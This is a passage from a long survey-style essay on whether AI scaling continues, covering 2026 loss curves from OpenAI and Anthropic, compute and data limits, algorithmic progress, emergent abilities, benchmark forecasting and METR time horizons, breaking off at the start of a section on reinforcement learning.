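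One possible explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Ten days before OpenAI released its losses, Tom Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* that extra AI labour had already roughly doubled the speed of progress, and that a shortage of compute had not prevented this. If he is right, AI could account for a good part of the change. But doubling the speed of research would not raise 0.022 to 0.156, so something else must have contributed unless the effect on pretraining was unusually large.

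*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, offers a more mundane explanation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years while its stock of chips kept growing. Once its engineers fixed the problem, they could apply all the delayed improvements together and then use the spare compute for larger runs. Outsiders usually estimate that training the largest models takes three or four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 left enough time for such a run. gw does not claim to know that this happened, only that any other explanation should have to improve on it.

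This account has the advantage of explaining the flat stretch as well as the drop. If it is right, the loss should soon return to a slower decline, because a company can release a backlog only once. If AI labour is the main cause, the fast decline should continue, and perhaps steepen as the models improve. The two causes can operate together, and 13 data points are too few to say how much each contributed.

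The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI tests its models on code, and developers have been training recent models on more of it. Training on more code and less of everything else could improve a model's results on this test without improving its predictions in general. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artefact but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small.

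Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* offers some evidence against the objection about code. Ivanov measured 19 open-weight models, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all dating from after the models' training. Losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, and the choice of mixture made little difference to the main result, an estimate of how fast models improve at a given loss. Individual datasets agreed less well. The agreement among the mixtures makes it less likely that OpenAI's models got better only at code, but doesn't rule it out, because the sample contains none of OpenAI's closed models and OpenAI may have changed its training mixture more sharply than other developers did.

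Another difficulty is that changing the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, shifts perplexity systematically, as Taylor and McCoy explain in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*. OpenAI moved to a tokeniser with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the plot does not correct for this. If the new tokens held 5% more code on average, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 per new token would equal 0.861 per old token, an improvement on GPT-4 that the plot does not show. Such an error would make the flat stretch look flatter than it was and exaggerate the later acceleration. It would not create the 2026 drop unless OpenAI had changed tokenisers again, this time to one with shorter tokens.

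Another reason for caution is that METR found no matching break in its own index of model capability or in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmark results. According to Techkoll, three METR researchers tentatively suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so benchmark scores can rise while the base model's loss hardly changes. If so, the break in the loss could be real without appearing in either index.

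### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic responded on 4 December by publishing its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, was the first author of the 2020 scaling law paper. The curve begins with Claude 1 in 2023 and ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a markedly lower loss, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

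METR's researchers think Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that they attribute part of the difference to the years before, when Anthropic's loss kept falling and OpenAI's was fairly flat. This favours the idea of a backlog. Researchers at both companies use AI heavily, so faster research alone should have sped up both declines by similar amounts, but the change was smaller at Anthropic, whose loss had not stalled.

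The two sets of losses are on different scales, because each company tests its models on its own code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the exchange, relays Kaplan's advice to compare only the slopes. Even the slopes can mislead. For example, two companies might test the same pair of models, but half of the first company's code might be licence notices and other boilerplate that both models predict almost perfectly. If the old model has a loss of 1.2 on the other half and the new one has a loss of 1.0, the first company reports a fall from 0.6 to 0.5. The second company, which has no boilerplate, reports a fall from 1.2 to 1.0, twice as large, for the same improvement. It is safer to compare each company's recent slope with its own earlier one, and METR's observation is based on that comparison.

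No outsider can repeat either test. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) emphasises that every company would be scoring itself on private code. Companies can also change the score without changing what a model can do, for instance through the format of the evaluation. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives some text a probability of zero, however capable it is otherwise. Neither company had an obvious reason to distort its record, which it began long before anyone proposed limits based on it, but developers would have a reason if such limits came into force.

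### A law in compute has no dates in it

Both companies plotted their losses against time rather than compute, so the curves reflect decisions about what to build as well as the scaling law. If a company trains three models in a row with the same compute and methods, the loss will stay level during that period even though the scaling law still holds. OpenAI's curve is therefore weak evidence that scaling failed during the flat stretch or that the law changed when the loss fell steeply in 2026.

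Effective compute is the compute used in a run multiplied by any gain in the efficiency of the training methods. How much more of it OpenAI needed to get from 0.91 to 0.76 depends on the floor. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, OpenAI needed about 7 times as much if the floor is 0.3, about 21 times if it is 0.5, and about 85 times if it is 0.6. All of these increases are plausible for a company in OpenAI's position over three and a half years. We can't tell from these figures alone whether the increase came from larger runs or better methods. That would require plotting the same points against training compute, which Raschka asked for on the day OpenAI published.

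Anthropic has released part of the missing information. Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, who also co-wrote the 2020 scaling law paper, wrote that people tend to overestimate how much compute Anthropic's models take. According to 凤凰网's report of his account, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, took less than 10^26 operations each to train, and many took far less. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, took about 2 × 10^25. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore used less than five times the estimated compute of a model four years older. Better methods and better data must account for much of the improvement since then, at least at Anthropic.

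### Chips, power and money

Whether prediction error keeps falling depends on how fast the inputs can grow. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. If training runs grow in step with chip sales and methods stay the same, Hoffmann and colleagues' constants imply that sixfold growth removes 23% of the avoidable loss each year, and 2.5-fold growth removes 13%. The yearly reduction would shrink by almost half even though the scaling law still held.

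Training runs need not grow at the same rate as sales, however, because companies use most of their chips for other things, such as experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of the largest AI data centres puts Colossus 2 in Tennessee first, with an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers. That is enough for about 700,000 H100s, a chip Nvidia sold in 2023, at 1.35 kilowatts each including the rest of the server. At 40% of their peak speed, they would perform 10^26 operations in about four days. Using a whole site for one run would be difficult in practice, and other work would have to wait. But a company would not have to wait for new power stations to train a model with ten times the compute of this year's Claude models.

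The input that runs short first varies by place. In the United States, the constraint is increasingly power and permission to build. Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. China has abundant energy but too few chips. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of the country's largest, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

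The financial limit may be closer than the physical ones. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of up to about $740 billion for 2026, according to Fortune's figures from October, up from roughly $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Growth at that rate, about 80% a year, cannot last long, because two more years of it would take the four companies to about $2.4 trillion in 2028, some 8% of the present US economy. The Next Web reported in October that the building boom had already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in.

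Scaling would continue more slowly if that growth ended. If spending stayed level and better chips let the same money buy 40% more computing each year, training compute would grow 1.4-fold a year and the avoidable loss would fall by about 5% a year. This would conflict both with forecasts that scaling will stop and with forecasts that need the pace of 2026 to continue.

### The stock of text

Text is harder to buy than chips. In *Will We Run Out of Data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the effective stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They project that training will use all of it between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if developers train small models on unusually large amounts of text. Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models in 2025 on about 36 trillion tokens, and three doublings of that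 amount would nearly equal the estimated stock.

The shortage will arrive sooner if developers train small models on more tokens per parameter. At the balanced ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^26 operations needs about 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of the central estimate of 300 trillion. The full stock would support a run of nearly 3 × 10^28 operations, almost 300 times as large. At 200 tokens per parameter, as for a small model meant to be cheap to run, a run of 10^26 operations needs 58 trillion tokens, about a fifth of the stock.

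Developers can also use the same text several times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens to find out how much repetition is worth. They adapted the Chinchilla formula by replacing the number of training tokens with a smaller effective number:

D′ = U + 15.4 × U × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))

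Here U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of times the model sees them again after the first pass. Four passes give an R of 3 and are worth 3.7 times the distinct text, almost as good as four times as much fresh text. Each further pass adds less. Sixteen passes are worth 10.6 times the distinct text, forty are worth 15.2 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times. Villalobos and colleagues had already allowed for repetition in their estimate of 300 trillion tokens, so multiplying it by four would count repetition twice. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that developers short of prose could fill part of the gap with computer code without harming results on language tasks.

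Developers could also use synthetic data, which is text that models write for training other models. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, trained a series of models, each mainly on the output of the one before. Rare patterns disappeared first, and after several generations the output was badly degraded. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that the collapse did not occur when they kept the original human text and added synthetic text to it. Their experiment is closer to real practice, because developers have little reason to discard human text.

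Synthetic text can avoid causing collapse without being very useful. It is most useful when something outside the model adds information. If a model writes a hundred programs and a computer keeps the five that run correctly, those five carry information about what works that the unfiltered output lacked. No comparable check exists for an essay on the causes of the First World War. The supply of good synthetic text will probably grow fastest in mathematics and programming, and a test on held-out code would detect its effect.

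### Better algorithms, some of which need scale

Improved methods lower the loss without more chips or text. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates this effect by comparing models from different years that reached the same loss. Its results imply that the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. Chip sales are now growing at the same rate, so together the two would multiply effective compute by about six every year.

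Multiplying them assumes that they are independent, and they may not be. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the factor of 22,000 by removing the main innovations of the period from small models one at a time. These experiments accounted for a factor of less than 10, and other innovations in the literature added a further factor of less than 10. They found most of the missing gain when they trained models of several sizes and compared the transformer with the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage was modest at small scale but grew with compute. When they extrapolated to the largest models of 2023, it was the largest single contribution to a total gain of a factor of 6,930.

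Suppose that the avoidable loss is a/C^α under an old method and b/C^β under a new one, where C is compute. To match the new method, the old one needs more compute by a factor proportional to C^(β/α − 1). If β equals α, the new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If β is even slightly larger, the proportion saved keeps growing with scale, so the new method is scale-dependent.

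Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. The design might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. In the formula above, an exponent 11% larger would produce that difference. A team that tried the design only on small models might well abandon it.

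If compute stopped growing, then, developers would lose both the direct benefit of larger runs and the part of algorithmic progress that appears only in larger runs. Davidson accepts this argument but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress over short intervals. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3 times. To remove the effect of scale, it should train a model with the 2026 methods on only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that model, the corrected gain is 2.5 times, which is only modestly lower.

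The example shows that the correction could be small, but its size depends on numbers that Davidson made up, and only the companies can supply the real ones. McCandlish's statement about the Claude models is some evidence for a small correction. If Anthropic lowered its loss through 2026 with runs that mostly stayed below 10^26 operations, its methods improved without enormous increases in the size of its runs. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues suggest a larger correction, but they rely mostly on one innovation, the transformer, which may have been exceptional.

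### The AI100 panel and the case for limits

The most prominent recent statement that scaling is near its limits comes from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that has an expert panel assess the field every five years. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the latest panel, which had 12 members and published its report on 10 November 2026. According to Constantin's summary, the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but finds that developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for frontier models is too expensive. It expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason.

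The panel published 12 days before OpenAI released its losses, which are hard to reconcile with the view that pretraining is in decline. Its warning about data is reasonable for the next few years but overstated for 2026, because the central estimate of the stock of text still leaves room for much larger balanced runs, and training on the same text a few times reduces quality very little. The panel may have meant high-quality text, which is scarcer than text in general.

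The panel and its critics may disagree less about cost than they seem to. McCandlish's figures suggest that, because of better algorithms, a leading model now takes less compute than most outsiders assumed. The panel also expects progress to depend on better algorithms. One can describe this trend as the end of scaling, because the size of each run matters less than it did, or as its continuation, because the loss keeps falling and effective compute keeps growing. The second description is more useful for forecasting the loss.

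The panel's strongest point is that "AI is not yet paying its way". It finds no effect yet in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. Investors have paid for the growth in computing power because they expect future profits. If those profits are late, spending could fall sharply, even though each additional chip would still lower prediction error by the predicted amount. Such a fall would be much more abrupt than the gradual slowdown that follows from level spending, and scaling laws cannot help predict it.

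Developers may also choose to stop. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote on 30 November that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this had significantly hurt its competitive position. Pachocki proposes that companies not go below an agreed loss until they can monitor their models to a specified standard. Kaplan also wants common measures but warns that a cap on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. On a plot of loss against time, a voluntary pause would look the same as a failure of pretraining. In late 2024 outsiders heard rumours of a plateau but could not find out its cause, and they would be in the same position again unless companies published their training compute along with their losses.

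## From lower prediction error to new abilities

Between GPT-4 and late 2026, the loss of OpenAI's base models fell from about 0.91 to 0.76. A hospital cannot work out from those figures whether a model will summarise a patient's notes correctly, nor can a government work out whether the model could break into a power company's network. The third premise, that lower loss brings abilities people can foresee, covers forecasts of how well models will do on average over many tasks and forecasts of when they will gain a particular ability. These two kinds of forecast have very different track records.

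### The dispute over sudden jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Developers cannot predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the results of smaller models. GPT-3's leap in three-digit addition fits the definition, as does the improvement on MMLU, the broad academic exam on which Chinchilla beat Gopher. Models trained with up to about 10^22 operations did no better than guessing on MMLU, but models trained with a few times 10^23 did much better. Wei and colleagues asked whether further scaling would add more abilities in this way. If it did, developers would not know in advance which abilities a larger model would have.

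A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that such jumps could be a mirage created by the scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) sets out their central claim that all-or-nothing scores make abilities look sudden, while continuous scores show the same models improving smoothly and predictably. For example, if a ten-token answer counts as correct only when every token is right, and a model has the same chance of getting each token right, its chance of a correct answer is the per-token chance raised to the tenth power.

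| Loss per token | Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.51 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.36 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 0.22 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 0.11 | 90% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 90.4% |

The middle column rises in nearly even steps, while the last column barely changes at first and then rises sharply. On a 100-question test, the model with 60% accuracy per token would more likely than not score zero, so a chart of the results would show zero and then a sudden jump.

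A forecaster who had recorded the per-token figures could have predicted the leap. The leap is still real for the user, since a ten-digit account number with only nine correct digits is useless. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that if "emergent" means unpredictable, changing the scoring method can make the emergence disappear. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* points out that they did not tell anyone to stop using all-or-nothing scores.

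Some abilities still appear abruptly when measured with continuous scores. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) followed models through training and plotted their exam results against loss instead of size. On MMLU and a Chinese exam called C-Eval, they measured accuracy and two continuous scores: the probability the model gave to the right option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. All three began to improve markedly only once the loss had dropped below a certain threshold. Du and colleagues therefore proposed calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. By this definition, a small model with long training can gain an ability before a large model with short training does. But they found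 the threshold by looking at models on both sides of it. A developer whose models all had losses above the threshold would have had little evidence for predicting where it was.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps and leave others. One kind of remaining jump appears when researchers train the same network several times from different random starting points. Some runs learn the task, others don't, and few end up in between. If one run in ten learns it at a small size and nine in ten at a larger size, the average over many runs rises gradually, even though no single run improved gradually. For a company that can afford only one large run, whether the network learns the task depends partly on chance.

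### How multiple-choice scores lose touch with scale

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how a predictable loss turns into an erratic test score. "Downstream" tasks are those that people test models on after pretraining. To score a multiple-choice question, a program starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could have written. The program converts this logarithm into a probability, then divides by the total probability of the listed options to get the right answer's share. Finally, it awards one point if that share is the largest and zero otherwise.

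For example, suppose a multiple-choice question asks which gas plants absorb for photosynthesis, and the options are carbon dioxide, oxygen, nitrogen and helium. A small model gives 2% of its probability to carbon dioxide, 1% to oxygen and 0.5% to each of the others. The remaining 96% goes to text that isn't among the options. Carbon dioxide has the highest probability of the four, so the model is marked correct. A larger model has learned that questions about plants and gases nearly always have one of two answers, and it gives 3% to carbon dioxide and 4% to oxygen. Its penalty on the right answer is 3.51, down from the small model's 3.91, as a scaling law would suggest, but it is marked wrong because oxygen now has the highest probability.

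Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect in five families of models on a dozen well-known benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between score and training compute across the models in a family. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log probability of the correct answer. When they divided that answer's probability by the total for all the options, only 40% did. Converting the resulting shares into right-or-wrong marks weakened the correlation further. Using the Brier score did not restore it, because that score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Continuous scores, which in 2023 had explained away some jumps, therefore do not make exam results predictable in general. A forecaster would also have to predict how much probability the model gives to each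 wrong answer, which the scaling laws for loss don't cover.

### Predicting scores from small models

Several teams have nevertheless tried to predict exam results. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. They predicted loss from compute, and then the average error rate on a set of tasks from loss:

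Error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

L is the loss, and ε is roughly the error rate of random guessing. The other two constants, k and γ, come from the fit. The formula implies that a model with a very high loss does about as well as random guessing, and that its error rate drops faster and faster as the loss falls.

Gadre and colleagues fitted this formula to six small models and used it to predict the performance of a model trained with about 20 times as much compute as all six together. Over 17 tasks, the predicted average error rate was off by between 0.05% and 2.9% of the true value, depending on the training text. For HellaSwag alone, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short passage, the prediction was off by 26% to 82%. The accuracy of the average also depended on the largest of the six models. When they left it out of the fit, their best result went from 0.05% off to 10.6% off. The choice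 of tasks was also favourable, because they had kept only those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters already beat chance by at least ten percentage points. This excluded any ability that had not yet appeared.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined all 46 tasks in the same data separately. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, results got worse with scale, rose and fell, improved abruptly only at larger scales, were too noisy to use or showed no trend. This is compatible with Gadre and colleagues' accurate forecast of the average, because errors on individual tasks can cancel out. If a forecast is 8 points too high on one task and 7 points too low on another, the average of the two is off by half a point.

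Small changes in the experiment could also change the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one team's results rose and fell, while another team, which used more answer options, found a clean scaling law. The text used to measure the loss mattered too. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared collections of training text on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. One collection looked better when they measured loss on web pages, and another looked better when they measured it on code. OpenAI measured its published losses on code, which makes its curve a doubtful guide to abilities unrelated to programming.

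The most optimistic study comes from Apple. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) predicts accuracy directly from compute, without using the loss. Its formula is −ln Q = A/C^α, where Q is accuracy adjusted for lucky guesses, C is compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. If α were 0.3, ten times the compute would halve −ln Q, so the new accuracy would be the square root of the old one. A model that got 0.4% of answers right would rise to 6%, then 25%, 50%, 71% and 84% with each further tenfold increase. The same formula can therefore produce a long flat stretch, a steep climb and a gradual levelling off.

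Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested the formula on 12 benchmarks, in runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute as those used to fit it. The predictions were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. In a direct comparison, predicting the loss first and then the benchmark scores from it, as Gadre and colleagues did, gave errors about three times as large, because errors in the first step carried over into the second.

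These results are good, but they depend on conditions that Krajewski and colleagues list. The training recipe and mixture of data stayed the same. When they trained on ordinary web pages with little code or mathematics, results on code and mathematics fell to chance level. They fitted only runs that scored at least five points above chance, because weaker results were too noisy. A factor of 6.7 is also a modest step compared with OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's results on groups of programming problems, which used models with a thousandth of the compute. Like Gadre and colleagues, they tested models before post-training, whereas people use models after it.

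Zhang and colleagues did include post-training in their study of the best scores at each level of compute. For a base model trained with 10^24 operations, they estimate that the best post-trained versions can score 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard mathematics problems and 42% on graduate-level science questions. Base models already scored close to the best post-trained models on tests of knowledge, but far below them on mathematics and following instructions. As compute increased, the best post-trained scores rose steadily, while the base models' scores often fell. Compute therefore seems to be a better guide to how well a model could perform after post-training than to how well it performs straight after pretraining.

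Zhang and colleagues predicted later models at levels of compute that earlier models had already reached, and deliberately did not extrapolate to higher levels. Knowing the compute improved the forecasts only moderately. The share of new models under the predicted boundary was off by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a forecast that ignored compute and used one constant per benchmark.

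### Equal loss, unequal ability

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a 2025 finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they were pretrained on the same data. This held across different sizes, settings, architectures and even tokenisers. But it can still be hard to predict which abilities a base model will have at a given loss before anyone has trained a model to that loss.

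After pretraining, a model's abilities can improve substantially with almost no change in loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, and its reasoning model o3, from April 2025, had nearly equal loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and o3 scores 149. The difference came from post-training and longer reasoning. Epoch AI builds the index by assigning each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best fit the known results. The zero point is arbitrary, so the gap between two scores can't be read as a percentage improvement. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models have gained about 16.6 points a year, and at that rate 22 points is about 16 months of progress.

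Pachocki argues that most techniques in modern AI draw out an intelligence that comes from pretraining. The comparison is consistent with this, since o3's training might have achieved little with a much weaker base model. But it refutes the stronger view that loss alone is enough to estimate roughly how capable the finished model is. A regulator who looked only at loss in April 2025 would have missed o3's improvement.

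One pair of models could be an exception, so a larger sample helps. Ivanov fitted a formula to 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026. It predicts a model's ECI score from the model's release date and its base model's loss, and accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with the same loss, the formula implies a gain of 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models overall gained 13.3 points a year, so ability at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (interval 35% to 75%).

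Release date stands in for everything apart from loss that improved over those 18 months, including better use of long reasoning and more practice on the kinds of problems that benchmarks contain, so the 52% is not the share of progress due to post-training. The sample also leaves out the largest single change, the switch to reasoning models, because all 19 models had already made it. At 6.9 points a year, the gain from GPT-4o to o3 would have taken more than three years.

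Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies' closed models. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially under such a cap, because developers would then put all their effort into whatever was still allowed. The historical rate would probably be too low an estimate in that case.

### Forecasting the average

Individual benchmark scores are erratic, but broad averages have been fairly orderly. Extending a trend of 16.6 points a year from o3's score of 149 gives 175 for November 2026. *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, reported that month that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. This is a retrospective check, and Epoch AI's estimates of the trend vary. Its September 2026 estimate, about 14 points a year since September 2024, would have given 171. Even so, a miss of three points is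 small compared with the 25 points gained since o3.

METR's time horizon is a more concrete average. METR times skilled people on a collection of mostly software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits an S-shaped curve:

Success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes people, h is the model's horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon and a b of 1 would complete 89% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. These times measure how hard a task is for people, and the model itself may need only minutes.

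In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. These two points alone imply a slightly slower doubling, every 4.2 months, but they are not strictly comparable because METR measured the later one on new and harder tasks.

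Doubling times change, however. In early 2025, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend would give a horizon of about seven hours by now, roughly a quarter of the actual figure. *The Customer Is the Builder* found a shortfall of the same size with its own trend.

METR's time horizons depend on how long people take to complete the tasks, which METR cannot know precisely. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and taking the failed ones into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.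 If all the human times were too short by a factor of 2.3, a rise from 1 hour to 27 hours would really be from 2.3 hours to 62, which is the same number of doublings.

This protection fails if the error grows with task length. METR may have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data. If the people timed on the longest tasks worked twice as fast as those timed on the shortest, the real rise would be from 1 hour to 54 hours. Progress would then be faster than it looks, with a doubling time between those two points of 3.5 months instead of 4.2.

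Whether average scores have recently started rising faster depends on which tests they include. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without external tools, but it had too little early data to be sure.

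A company's average can also speed up or slow down. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. One company's pace can also double while the frontier advances at a steady rate, if that company had been catching up.

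The largest doubt about these averages is whether they describe ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizons that forecasters infer from ECI scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a definite right answer, but much research work has neither, so a steady trend on benchmarks can be a poor guide to performance on such work.

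### Forecasting one ability

When OpenAI published its losses, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that AI could destroy humanity, replied in a remark quoted by Mowshowitz that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. As far as the published record shows, he is right about abilities that no existing model has, which are the ones that worry him. Taken literally, though, his claim goes slightly too far. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on sorted groups of programming problems, and Krajewski and colleagues predicted a dozen benchmarks to within a few points. Both forecast improvement on tasks that smaller models could already do some of the time. OpenAI had excluded the 15 hardest problems, and Krajewski and colleagues had excluded results close to chance.

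The step from GPT-4o to o3 strengthens the objection because it means the question has no single answer. Suppose someone in 2024 had correctly calculated that a model like GPT-4o would need a loss of 0.80 to complete a certain kind of cyberattack. Better post-training might have made the same attack possible at 0.90, so the forecast would have been wrong about the product even though it was right about the base model.

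A developer can predict such jumps somewhat better by testing the parts of a task separately. If an attack needs ten steps and a model manages each one 60% of the time, it will complete the whole attack in about 6 attempts out of 1,000, and a test of the whole attack will probably record no successes. Tests of the individual steps would show the 60% rate, and the developer could then calculate that raising it to 90% would bring the overall rate to about 35%. As with the ten tokens, the jump is predictable from a quantity that changes smoothly, in this case the success rate on each step. The calculation assumes that failures at different steps are independent and, more importantly, that somebody has already thought of the attack and broken it into steps.

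This is a practical problem for Pachocki's proposal that companies agree not to go below a certain loss. To choose the limit, they would need to know which dangerous abilities appear just below it. At present they can find out only by training a model to that level, post-training it as well as they can, and testing what it does.

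## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as further ways to scale

How well a company can post-train a model depends partly on how much compute it spends, and the finished model usually does better with more compute for each answer. People call both of these scaling, along with adding compute to pretraining, though the three follow different curves.

| What grows | What improves | Usual shape | When the developer pays |
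|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | Loss | Power law falling towards a floor | Once per model |
| Reinforcement learning compute | Success rate on checkable tasks | S-curve rising towards a ceiling | Once per model |
| Inference-time compute | Success rate | Steady gain for each tenfold increase, until it flattens | For every answer |

The pretraining curve is called a law because it predicted the results of training runs thousands of times larger than those used to fit it. The newer curves for reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have held up so far, but in much easier tests.

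### Learning from right and wrong answers

Reinforcement learning of this kind needs a large set of problems and a program that can tell whether an answer is right. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used about 53,000 mathematics problems. One round of their standard training went roughly like this:

1. The software picks 48 problems, and the model writes 16 attempts at each, with up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning before the answer.
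2. A checker compares each final answer with the known solution and gives the attempt +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.
3. The software subtracts the average reward for that problem from each attempt's reward. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is −0.5, so the right ones get a score of +1.5 and the wrong ones −0.5 (before some rescaling).
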